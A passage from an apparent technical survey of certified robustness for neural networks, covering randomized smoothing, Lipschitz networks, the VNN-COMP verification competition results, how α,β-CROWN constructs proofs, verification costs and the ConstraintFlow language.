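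The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. If an attacker moves x by a change δ, the cloud moves with it, and the old and new clouds still overlap heavily as long as δ is short compared with σ. Suppose the attacker could even redesign f, provided pA stayed the same. The most damaging design would put the wrong class wherever the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one. For Gaussian noise, that region is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With two classes, the probability of the original class then falls from pA to

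Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ),

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of length 1 is two standard deviations, so the original class drops from 99% to about 63% at worst and still wins the vote. At length 1.16 it drops to 50%.

This argument does not depend on how f works inside. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the formula gives the best guarantee possible from these probabilities alone. For any longer change, some base classifier with the same pA and pB would make class A lose the vote.

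### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. Use the Clopper–Pearson method from the first section to compute a lower limit for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate class with the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

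The last step treats all the other results as belonging to a single other class, which can only make the radius smaller. If σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 98.9% and the radius is about 1.15. If 99 of 100 copies agree, the share is the same, but the lower limit is only 91% and the radius is about 0.67.

The radius is limited even when every copy gets the same answer. After 100,000 identical answers, pA could still be as low as 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 1.9. Raising this limit to 2.5 would take about 24 million copies. More noise also raises the limit, but it makes the images harder to recognise.

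Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. Classifying a photograph without computing a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can still push the vote close to a tie and cause an abstention.

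### From noisy training to ready-made parts

The formula holds for any base classifier, but a classifier trained only on clean photographs often misclassifies noisy ones, which divides the vote and makes the certified radii small. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, on images with added noise. The resulting classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

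Retraining is inconvenient for a developer who already has a good classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of the classifier to clean up each noisy copy. The denoiser and the classifier together count as f, so the formula still applies. The method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, using a denoiser trained for the purpose.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised that figure to 71.1% without training anything. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. They found the stage of the model's noise schedule that matched σ and ran the model once from there. Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, but the classifier was more accurate on images cleaned in one step. Their explanation is that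 each further step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image.

A denoiser can also change what the image shows. Jang (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, calls images "hallucinated" when the denoiser has invented content, and uses the classifier's confidence to exclude them when retraining the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that the diffusion model misjudges badly and train the classifier on the results. Both papers report higher certified accuracy than earlier denoising methods, but both methods require retraining, which ready-made parts were supposed to avoid.

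Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to do the work of both denoiser and classifier. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level σ separately for each image. The formula assumes that σ is constant throughout the certified region, so they also smooth the network that chooses σ and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the radius certified for the choice of σ and the radius certified for the classification.

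| ImageNet results | Noisy copies per image | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at radius 0.5 (%) | At radius 1 (%) | At radius 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 67 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 100,000 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |

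The first three rows slightly overstate the methods' performance, because they use the best noise level for each radius, whereas a developer has to pick one. When Sun and colleagues ran the 2022 method with σ fixed at 0.5, it certified 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1, more than their own method, but nothing at 2, which is above the cap. Choosing the noise for each image therefore helped only at the largest radius. The gains they highlight are over another method that also adapts the noise.

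Lei and colleagues report beating the 2022 method at every radius, but they reran it with a weaker classifier. Compared with the original 2022 figures, their network does worse at radii 0.5 and 1 and better at radius 2. These differences are uncertain because the 2022 figures come from 1,000 test images and theirs from 500, giving margins of error of about 3 and 4 percentage points. The difference in speed is much clearer. With 10,000 copies, their smaller network certifies an image in 6 seconds, while their rerun of the 2022 method took 3 minutes 52 seconds. Another diffusion method, which denoises in several steps and repeats the vote, took 52 minutes.

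*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (May 2026) compared certification methods on ImageNet. Diffusion-based methods still had the highest certified accuracy, but the paper's own method was 9 to 12 times faster.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing can be compared with the certified training of the previous section. Changing all 3,072 colour values of an image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.43, so a certificate at radius 0.5 covers every such change. After some retraining of the classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the test images at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%. The ReLU network with the highest certified accuracy in the previous section had a certified accuracy of 65.1% and a clean accuracy of 79.2%. Smoothing gave about the same certified accuracy with far fewer mistakes on unaltered images, but it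 used models trained on much more data and its certificates are only probabilistic.

The advantage disappears for larger changes. A change of 8/255 to every value has length 1.74. Even at radius 1, the smoothed classifier certified only 35.5%, about what certified training achieves for the full 8/255. On ImageNet, attackers on the *RobustBench* leaderboard may change each value by up to 4/255. Such a change can have length 6.1, far beyond every radius in the table.

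### Networks with a built-in speed limit

Sampling is unnecessary if the designer knows how fast a network's scores can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known L, give the certified radius for Euclidean length as

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

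One ordinary run of the network supplies both scores. SortNet, from the previous section, relies on the same idea.

Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a limit for the whole network, usually a loose one. In the two-input classifier from the first section, the first layer lengthens a change by a factor of at most √2. The last layer, which turns h1 and h2 into the gap between the two scores, lengthens it by a factor of at most √5. The gap therefore changes at a rate of at most √10, or 3.16. At the input (0.3, 0.4) the gap is 0.8, so the class is certain to stay the same within a distance of 0.8/3.16 = 0.25. The nearest input with a different class is 0.57 away. In a network with dozens of layers, the product can overestimate the rate so much that the certified radius is too small to be useful.

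Designers therefore build each layer from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. An ordinary training step would leave the matrices no longer orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies: penalise departures from orthogonality, compute the weights through a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix, or restrict each update to the set of orthogonal matrices. A penalty alone keeps the matrices only close to orthogonal, so the limit no longer strictly holds. Training must also reward a wide gap between the scores, or the certificates will be correct but cover only tiny changes to the input.

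In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks by moving along the set of orthogonal matrices, and scaled them up to two billion weights. The networks combine information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the values by one position, which leaves lengths unchanged. The largest network trained for small changes certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, with 57.0% clean accuracy. Another, trained for larger changes, certified 22.4% at a radius of 1 with 41.0% clean accuracy, while the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2% at that radius. Their networks were still improving as they grew.

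Smoothing certifies more than twice as many images at a radius of 1, partly because Carlini and colleagues used models trained on extra data. The Lipschitz network needs one run per image instead of 10,000, and its certificates involve no sampling error. But they depend on the value of L, and a later section describes implementations that used an incorrect value.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers, contain attention layers. These layers multiply the input by itself, so there is no overall limit on how fast their output can change. Designers can replace them with versions that have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other Lipschitz networks. Smoothing does not have this difficulty, and the networks of Lei and colleagues are transformers. A later section describes how the voting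 idea applies to text prompts.

### Certifying a model through queries alone

The sampling procedure needs only the class that f assigns to each noisy copy. A certification service could therefore send the copies to a customer's model over the internet and count the predicted classes, without seeing the weights, which many companies refuse to share. The model's answers may vary at random, since the proof also covers random functions. *Denoised Smoothing* reports the first provable defence of commercial image-recognition services, although the results were weaker when the denoiser was built without access to the classifier's internals.

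The certificate would apply only to the smoothed classifier, so a customer who kept using the original model by itself would have no guarantee. For the guarantee to hold, the customer must add noise and take a vote on every input in use, which reduces accuracy. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is right on 88.6% of ImageNet images by itself, but on at most 82.8% after smoothing.

If a certification service paid a provider a tenth of a cent per image, a certificate based on 100,000 copies would cost $100. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the runs of the network with an approximation. They treat the inner layers as linear near the image, derive a simple probability distribution for the outputs and sample from that. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi, the method ran up to 494 times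 faster. But it needs access to the network's internals, so it would not work through queries alone. The confidence limit also comes from samples of the approximate distribution, so a certificate for the real network depends on how accurate the approximation is.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. For the camera in the first section, that could mean 108 false certificates an hour, although a false certificate does harm only if the input also changes in a way that exploits it. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unacceptable where security is critical, and argue that lowering it would take many more copies. But with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies that all agree, reducing the allowed chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the radius only from 1.91 to 1.77, without any more copies. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended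 little on the allowed chance of error. The number of queries is a much greater obstacle than the chance of a false certificate.

### Rotations, lighting and generated variations

Cameras rarely produce the kind of change these certificates cover. Brightening every colour value of an ImageNet photograph by a tenth of the full scale is a change of length 39, while the largest radius in the table above is 2. A tilted camera or a passing cloud can move an image just as far without confusing a person. The certified digit networks in the previous section handled such lighting changes worse than ordinary networks.

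The proof also works when the noise affects something other than individual pixels. Suppose a service brightens or darkens the whole photograph by a random amount b, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and takes a vote over the results. Brightening by one amount and then by another is the same as brightening by their sum, so b can replace the image in the formula. If 99% of the copies get the same class, the winning class stays the same for every brightness change up to 0.1 × 2.33, or 23% of the full scale. Such a change can have length 90, which the certificate can cover because it applies to only one direction of change. It would not cover changes to a few pixels, and it assumes that no value gets cut off at black or white.

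Rotation is harder to certify because a computer that rotates a digital photograph must estimate new pixel values between the old ones. Rotating by 5 degrees and then by 10 therefore gives a slightly different image from rotating by 15, and a valid certificate has to allow for the difference. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) reports that smoothing was extended to rotation and translation in 2021, and to meaning-preserving changes in general in 2022.

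Nobody has a simple formula for how fog or the time of day changes an image. A generative network that produced images from a short list of controls could take the formula's place, and the service could add noise to those controls. A certificate would then cover every image that the generator makes from nearby settings. Whether it also covered real fog would depend on the generator, and the method of Li, Zhao and colleagues in the previous section has the same weakness.

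## The verification competition and the cost of proofs as networks grow

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. A verifier that analyses the weights can give a certificate free of sampling error, but it needs more computation as the network grows. The best public record of what such verifiers can handle is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020, according to its website.

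### Rules and penalties

An instance consists of one network, one specification and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Every network comes as an ONNX file and every specification as a VNN-LIB file, so all the tools work on the same problem. A version of VNN-LIB released in 2026 can also express conditions on several runs of a network, such as a rule that a larger input must give a larger output.

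Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two have a graphics processor and fewer cores. The time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours, so each ACAS Xu instance had a limit of 116 seconds.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown". Guessing raises its expected score only if it guesses right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

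For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample. If the output violates the specification, they penalise the tool that reported a proof. A tool that reports a false proof goes unpenalised if no other tool finds a counterexample.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and nine extended ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. This result is less impressive than it looks, because 40% of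 the instances concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. All but one of the 124 unsolved instances came from three image benchmarks.

The 2026 edition took place in Lisbon in July, with 13 tools from 11 teams. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular instances (94%) and all 245 extended ones. The regular track was harder than in 2025 because it included several former extended benchmarks. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances and no recorded wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent, which mostly ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

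The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Average time limit in 2026 | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| cGAN, image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 100% | 95.2% |
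| CORA, digits and small photographs | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 30 seconds | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 62.5% | 61.5% |

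These percentages do not measure how many ordinary inputs a verifier can certify. For CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ViT, the proposers removed images that a simpler verifier could handle, along with most of the images with known counterexamples.

The competition also favours experts. Many teams adjust their tools to each benchmark, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, to estimate what a non-expert could achieve. It runs an attack, then tries to prove the specification without splitting the problem into cases. SuperSimple solved 1,551 (46%) of the regular instances, but only 544 were proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. A service for developers who know no formal methods would have to make up most of that difference for them.

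### Wrong and contradictory answers

In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a specification on one computer and satisfied it on another, because the two computers rounded results differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. Under the strict rule, which decided the official ranking, the tool NNV came first on CIFAR-100 with 190 proofs. The second rule also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to one millionth. Under that rule, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and its points on the benchmark fell from 1,900 to −1,140. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

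The SoundnessBench benchmark tests directly for false proofs. Its 50 instances in 2025 all had counterexamples that the designers had hidden from ordinary attacks, so any reported proof probably resulted from a bug. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18, and both tools earned points for them under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples.

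Under a rule the organisers changed in 2026, a counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Two contradictory answers can therefore both score. On 50 instances about cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. At least one of Vibecheck's counterexamples must have contradicted a proof reported by α,β-CROWN, yet neither tool lost points.

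ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It is impossible to judge whether all of these proofs are correct. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, but no other tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 instances.

α,β-CROWN gave more than 3,000 answers in the 2026 regular track, and the organisers recorded only one as wrong, on SoundnessBench. That is a good record, but it counts only errors that somebody detected. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having tools output their proofs, so that a separate program could check them.

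### How α,β-CROWN finds a proof

The two-neuron network from the section on aircraft is small enough to show the method. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and it computes

s = x1 + x2 − 1
r1 = max(0, s)
r2 = max(0, s + 0.1)
y = 0.15 + r1 − r2.

The requirement is y > 0. Intervals give a lower limit of −0.15 because they don't account for r1 and r2 both depending on s. CROWN, the tool's core bounding method, preserves this dependence by passing formulas through the network instead of numbers.

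If an unstable neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, two straight lines enclose the neuron's output:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1.

CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. Since y rises with r1, the lowest y calls for the lower line, r1 ≥ αs. Since y falls as r2 rises, r2 calls for the upper line. The second neuron's input lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so r2 ≤ 0.75s + 0.15. Substituting both lines gives

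y ≥ 0.15 + αs − (0.75s + 0.15) = (α − 0.75)s.

Replacing s with x1 + x2 − 1 gives a formula that depends only on the inputs, and its lowest value is easy to find. Over the permitted inputs, s ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. A slope of α = 0 gives a lower limit of −0.15, which is no better than the limit from intervals, while α = 1 gives −0.05 and α = 0.75 gives 0.

In a large network, each unstable neuron has its own slope. The tool improves all the slopes together by following the gradient, much as training adjusts weights. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if the search stops early, the bound may be looser but is still valid.

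Even the best slope narrowly fails here, because y must be greater than 0. The tool then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem on an unstable neuron, bounds each case, discards the cases it has proved and splits the rest again. Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases.

- If s ≥ 0, both neurons are on, and the formula gives y = 0.05.
- If s ≤ 0, then r1 = 0. The second neuron's input now lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so r2 ≤ 0.5s + 0.1 and y ≥ 0.05 − 0.5s.

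Evaluating the second formula over all the original inputs, where s can reach 0.2, would give a lower bound of only −0.05. The tool has to use the fact that s is not positive in this case, so it adds β·s to the bound, where β ≥ 0. The added term is never positive here, so the new bound is still valid. With β = 0.5, the terms in s cancel, leaving y ≥ 0.05, which completes the proof.

In this small example, the verifier could have restricted s directly. But a split deep inside a large network restricts the inputs in a way that no simple range can describe, and running a general-purpose solver on every case would be slow. Instead, β turns each restriction into one more number to adjust by gradient. The cases share the same weights and differ only in which neurons are fixed and in the values of α and β, so a graphics processor can bound many of them at once.

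The tool also adds inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neurons. In 2025 its developers introduced a way to discard parts of a case already proved safe. They report that this cut the running time by more than half for proofs that a controller keeps a system stable.

Verification has become much faster since Reluplex, which averaged about 2.7 hours for each proof of the first aircraft property. In 2026 α,β-CROWN took about two seconds, though on much faster hardware.

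### What makes a proof expensive

Gagandeep Singh told Seidlitz in 2023 that the best verifiers had gone from handling networks of a few hundred neurons to networks of as many as a million in five years. Huan Zhang, who leads the work on α,β-CROWN, put the figure in the millions in his interview with Schmidt Sciences. VGG-16, which α,β-CROWN handled in both years, has about 13.5 million ReLU neurons.

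Deeper networks take more computation to verify even when no splitting is necessary. The verifier must bound a neuron's input before it can draw the two lines, and the plain form of CROWN does this by working back from that neuron to the network's inputs. This takes 20 steps for the neurons in layer 20, 19 for those in layer 19, and so on, for a total of 210 steps in a 20-layer network. Interval bounds need one forward pass of 20 steps.

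A network's size is still a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 cGAN instances, whose networks have up to 68 million weights, but only 123 of the 200 ViT instances, whose networks have fewer than 80,000. The cGAN networks have five inputs that can vary, so a verifier can divide the input ranges into pieces. The ViT networks have 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would produce 2^3072 pieces, so the verifier has to split on neurons instead.

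The number of inputs a specification allows to change also matters. The VGG-16 instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. Changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer, and the rest of that layer keeps its exact values. Proofs about single-pixel changes are therefore no evidence that a verifier could handle changes to every pixel of an ImageNet photograph at a useful radius.

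The ViT networks are difficult to verify because their attention layers multiply varying quantities together, and straight lines enclose a product less tightly than they enclose a ReLU step. To make proofs feasible, the proposers reduced the transformers to two or three layers and replaced one of their standard steps. These networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

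Training also has a large effect. De Palma's comparison of teacher and student networks showed that a verifier may certify about 1% of images for an adversarially trained network and 64% for a certified one of the same design. Even certified networks can take a lot of computing time to check. For a 2026 benchmark, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, the mixed loss described earlier, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

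| Images and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wider CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wider CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

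The first network in the table has slightly higher clean and certified accuracy than the ReLU networks compared earlier for that radius. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks used about 830 hours of computing without producing an answer.

At 2/255 the timeouts also make it impossible to say which of the two networks is more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. If none were, the wider network would reach 60.3% and the narrower one 66.0%.

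For a fixed network, a larger radius usually makes a proof harder, as it did for Reluplex, because more neurons become unstable. Yet the CIFAR-10 networks for the larger radius had far fewer timeouts. This is probably because training for a large radius gives more weight to the interval bounds, which leaves fewer unstable neurons but also reduces accuracy much more.

Two networks that compute exactly the same function can even differ in difficulty. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that neurons which were always on or always off become unstable. For instance, if a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, its output is simply z. One could replace it with

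2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z),

which also equals z but contains two unstable neurons. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the ReluSplitter benchmark, and in 2026 it solved all of a smaller version. A service could use the same idea in reverse and look for an equivalent network that is easier to verify.

### Verification in a development pipeline

A manufacturer can run the verifier before release and does not need it in the product. Zhang compares this to the testing a carmaker already does on its other software. Commercial tools have begun to support this kind of verification. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example that uses the verifier through an interface available in MATLAB since release R2026a.

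Developers usually need more than one round of proofs. If the verifier finds a violation, the developer retrains or repairs the network. This changes weights that affect other inputs too, so every specification needs a new proof, including those that held before. A developer who requires robustness around 10,000 images and goes through 20 versions of the network would need 200,000 verifier runs, in line with the hundreds of thousands that Singh describes for industrial pipelines.

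This would take 116 days on one graphics processor at 50 seconds per run, roughly the average for the SABR and MTL-IBP networks in the earlier retuning experiments at 2/255. The runs are independent, so a hundred processors could finish in little more than a day, but the developer would still pay for the same amount of computing. The networks that Kaulen trained for the 2026 benchmark would take longer at 2/255, where the timeouts alone average 66 seconds per image for the narrower network and 143 for the wider one. Shorter time limits reduce the cost and, as the retuning experiments showed, may lose few proofs.

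Starting the program also takes time, which the competition subtracts from its results. α,β-CROWN takes 5.6 seconds to start, more than twice as long as a typical proof of the first aircraft property. Over 200,000 runs, that adds up to 13 days, but a service could avoid most of this by keeping the program loaded.

### Reusing earlier proofs

In 2023 Singh received an award from the US National Science Foundation to work on proof sharing and incremental verification, which reuse parts of earlier proofs instead of starting each run from scratch.

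Proof sharing helps when the network stays the same and the specification changes. In the two-input classifier from the first section, the gap between the scores is 1.5 − h1 + 2·h2, where h1 and h2 are the middle-layer values and are never negative, so the network chooses class 0 whenever h1 is below 1.5. Once a verifier has stored that fact, it can certify the square of radius 0.3 around the new input (0.5, 0.2) without analyzing the last layer, because x1 + x2, and therefore h1, is at most 1.3 in that square.

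In a deep network, the verifier would store a set of middle-layer values that it has proved safe, then check whether the values for a new specification fall inside that set. The saving depends on how often this happens. If half of the specifications matched at layer 4 of 10, and every layer took equally long, the total work would fall by 30%, minus the time for the checks.

Incremental verification applies when the specification stays the same and the network changes slightly. For the two-neuron network, the verifier computed three bounds, one in a failed attempt on the whole problem and one for each of the two cases. If a repair lowered the constant in y from 0.15 to 0.12, the verifier could skip the failed attempt and bound only the two cases, getting a lower limit of 0.02 for each. The new proof is as sound as one from scratch because the verifier bounds each case again with the new weights.

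Reusing the splits alone has a limited benefit. Each split turns one case into two, so a proof that ends with N cases includes N − 1 failed attempts. Skipping these avoids computing just under half of the bounds, which makes the proof at most twice as fast if every bound takes equally long. For a larger gain, the verifier must identify which of the old splits were unnecessary. After a major repair, the old splits may no longer suffice, and the verifier then has to continue splitting.

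VNN-COMP does not yet measure such savings because it runs each instance separately. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions.

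## ConstraintFlow and other tools for developers without formal training

In VNN-COMP, every instance comes with a network file, a specification and a time limit, and experts choose the verifier's settings. A developer who has just trained an image classifier must supply all of this and then interpret the answer. Newer tools automate much of the programming but give less help with deciding what to prove or judging whether a certificate is correct.

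### From a digit reader to a verifier query

Suppose a developer has trained a network to read handwritten digits and wants its answer to stay the same when an image undergoes small changes. Each image has 28×28 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. The developer has to turn "small" into a number, say 0.1 per pixel. No verifier can check whether that number matches the smudges and scanner noise in the images the network receives in use.

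The next step is to write the specification. In VNN-LIB, the competition's format, each image needs its own specification, with a lower and an upper limit for each of its 784 pixels, or 1,568 limits in all. A short script can generate the files, but hardly anyone could check them by reading. Cordeiro and colleagues add that the format had no precise definition of what a specification means, so no one could prove that a program reads or writes the files correctly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) provides such a definition for the new version.

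Developers can easily enter the size of a pixel change on the wrong scale, because programs that load training images usually rescale the pixel values. In the worked example for CTRAIN, a library for certified training, the pixel values in the digit images run from −0.42 to 2.82 after rescaling, a range 3.25 times as wide as the original. A change of 0.1 on the original scale is therefore 0.32 on the new one. If the developer enters 0.1 instead, the proof will cover changes of only 0.03 on the original scale, and the verifier's answer will look the same.

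The aircraft networks have this complication too. Property 1 covers intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away, an oddly precise distance. The code in MathWorks' example rescales each distance by subtracting 19,791.091 and dividing by 60,261, which turns the limit into exactly 0.6. Whoever wrote the property presumably chose a round number for the rescaled limit.

The network must also be in a format that the verifier accepts. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) report in *The CAISAR Platform* that the ONNX format defines 193 operations and that verifiers support only some of them. In their tests, the verifier Marabou failed on a whole set of queries because it could not handle an operation that joins two lists of numbers. A developer in this position has to rebuild the network without the operation or find another verifier.

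The verifier also has to be configured. MathWorks sets 17 options to run α,β-CROWN on a single aircraft property. It takes most of them from a file that the verifier's developers published for this benchmark, but changes one from "max" to "min" because its version of the networks reverses the sign of the outputs. The digit developer could not copy the list, because it tells the verifier to split the input ranges, which works well for the aircraft networks' five inputs but very badly for a digit image's 784. Kaulen and colleagues call careful tuning of α,β-CROWN crucial for strong results.

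If the answer is "unknown", the developer still does not know whether the network is robust around that image. A longer time limit, a different verifier, a smaller radius or certified training may settle the question. Until then, the image counts against certified accuracy, because leaving it out of the total would make the network look better than the proofs justify.

### ConstraintFlow

A verifier needs a rule for every kind of step in a network, so a developer whose network contains an unusual step has to wait for someone to write its rule. That person must derive the rule, prove on paper that it is sound, and program it. ConstraintFlow, a small programming language from the University of Illinois, shortens this work. In *ConstraintFlow* (2024), Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues used it to write DeepPoly, a well-known verifier with straight-line bounds similar to CROWN's, in 13 lines,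 while the existing version takes thousands of lines of C.

Without the parts that deal with straight lines, DeepPoly's rule for a ReLU step is the interval rule:

```
Relu -> prev[l] > 0 ? (prev[l], prev[u])
                    : (prev[u] < 0 ? (0, 0) : (0, prev[u]))
```

Here prev is the value that enters the step, and prev[l] and prev[u] are its lower and upper limits. The notation "a ? b : c" means b if a is true and c otherwise. As in IBP, the rule replaces negative limits with zero. For the first neuron of the earlier two-neuron network, it changes the limits from −0.2 and 0.2 to 0 and 0.2.

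The programmer also states, in one line, that the neuron's true value must never be below the lower limit or above the upper one. A checking program combines this condition with the rule into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, a general-purpose solver. Z3 looks for an input that is within the input limits but produces an output outside the computed limits. If the programmer had typed prev[l] instead of prev[u] at the end of the rule, the limits for the neuron above would be 0 and −0.2, and an input of 0.1 would expose the error. Singh and colleagues planted random mistakes of this kind in the rules for every operation, and the checker detected all of them.

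Z3 treats the limits as unknowns, so one check covers every value they could take. Each rule also guarantees what the next one assumes, so the result holds for networks with any number of layers. For steps that combine many inputs, the check holds only up to a chosen number of inputs. The table gives the total time to generate and prove the formula for four verifiers.

| Verifier | ReLU | Weighted sum of up to 2,048 inputs | Largest of up to 10 inputs |
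|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.4 seconds | 10 minutes | 4 seconds |
| RefineZono | 0.7 seconds | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| DeepZ | 0.6 seconds | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| DeepPoly | 1.1 seconds | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |

The paper's summary gives a time of "a few minutes", but checking rules for weighted sums can take longer. Even half an hour is acceptable, because a rule needs a new check only when somebody changes it.

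Automatic checking also makes it safer to try out new rules. One example is a step that outputs the largest of three inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3. The third input is always at least as large as the others, so the output equals it. DeepPoly's standard rule does not cover this case, because it requires the third input's lower limit to be strictly greater than the others' upper limits, and the second input's upper limit is also 2. The rule therefore uses the constant 2 as the output's lower bound and loses the connection to earlier neurons. Singh and colleagues changed "greater than" to "at least", and the checker confirmed that the tighter rule is sound.

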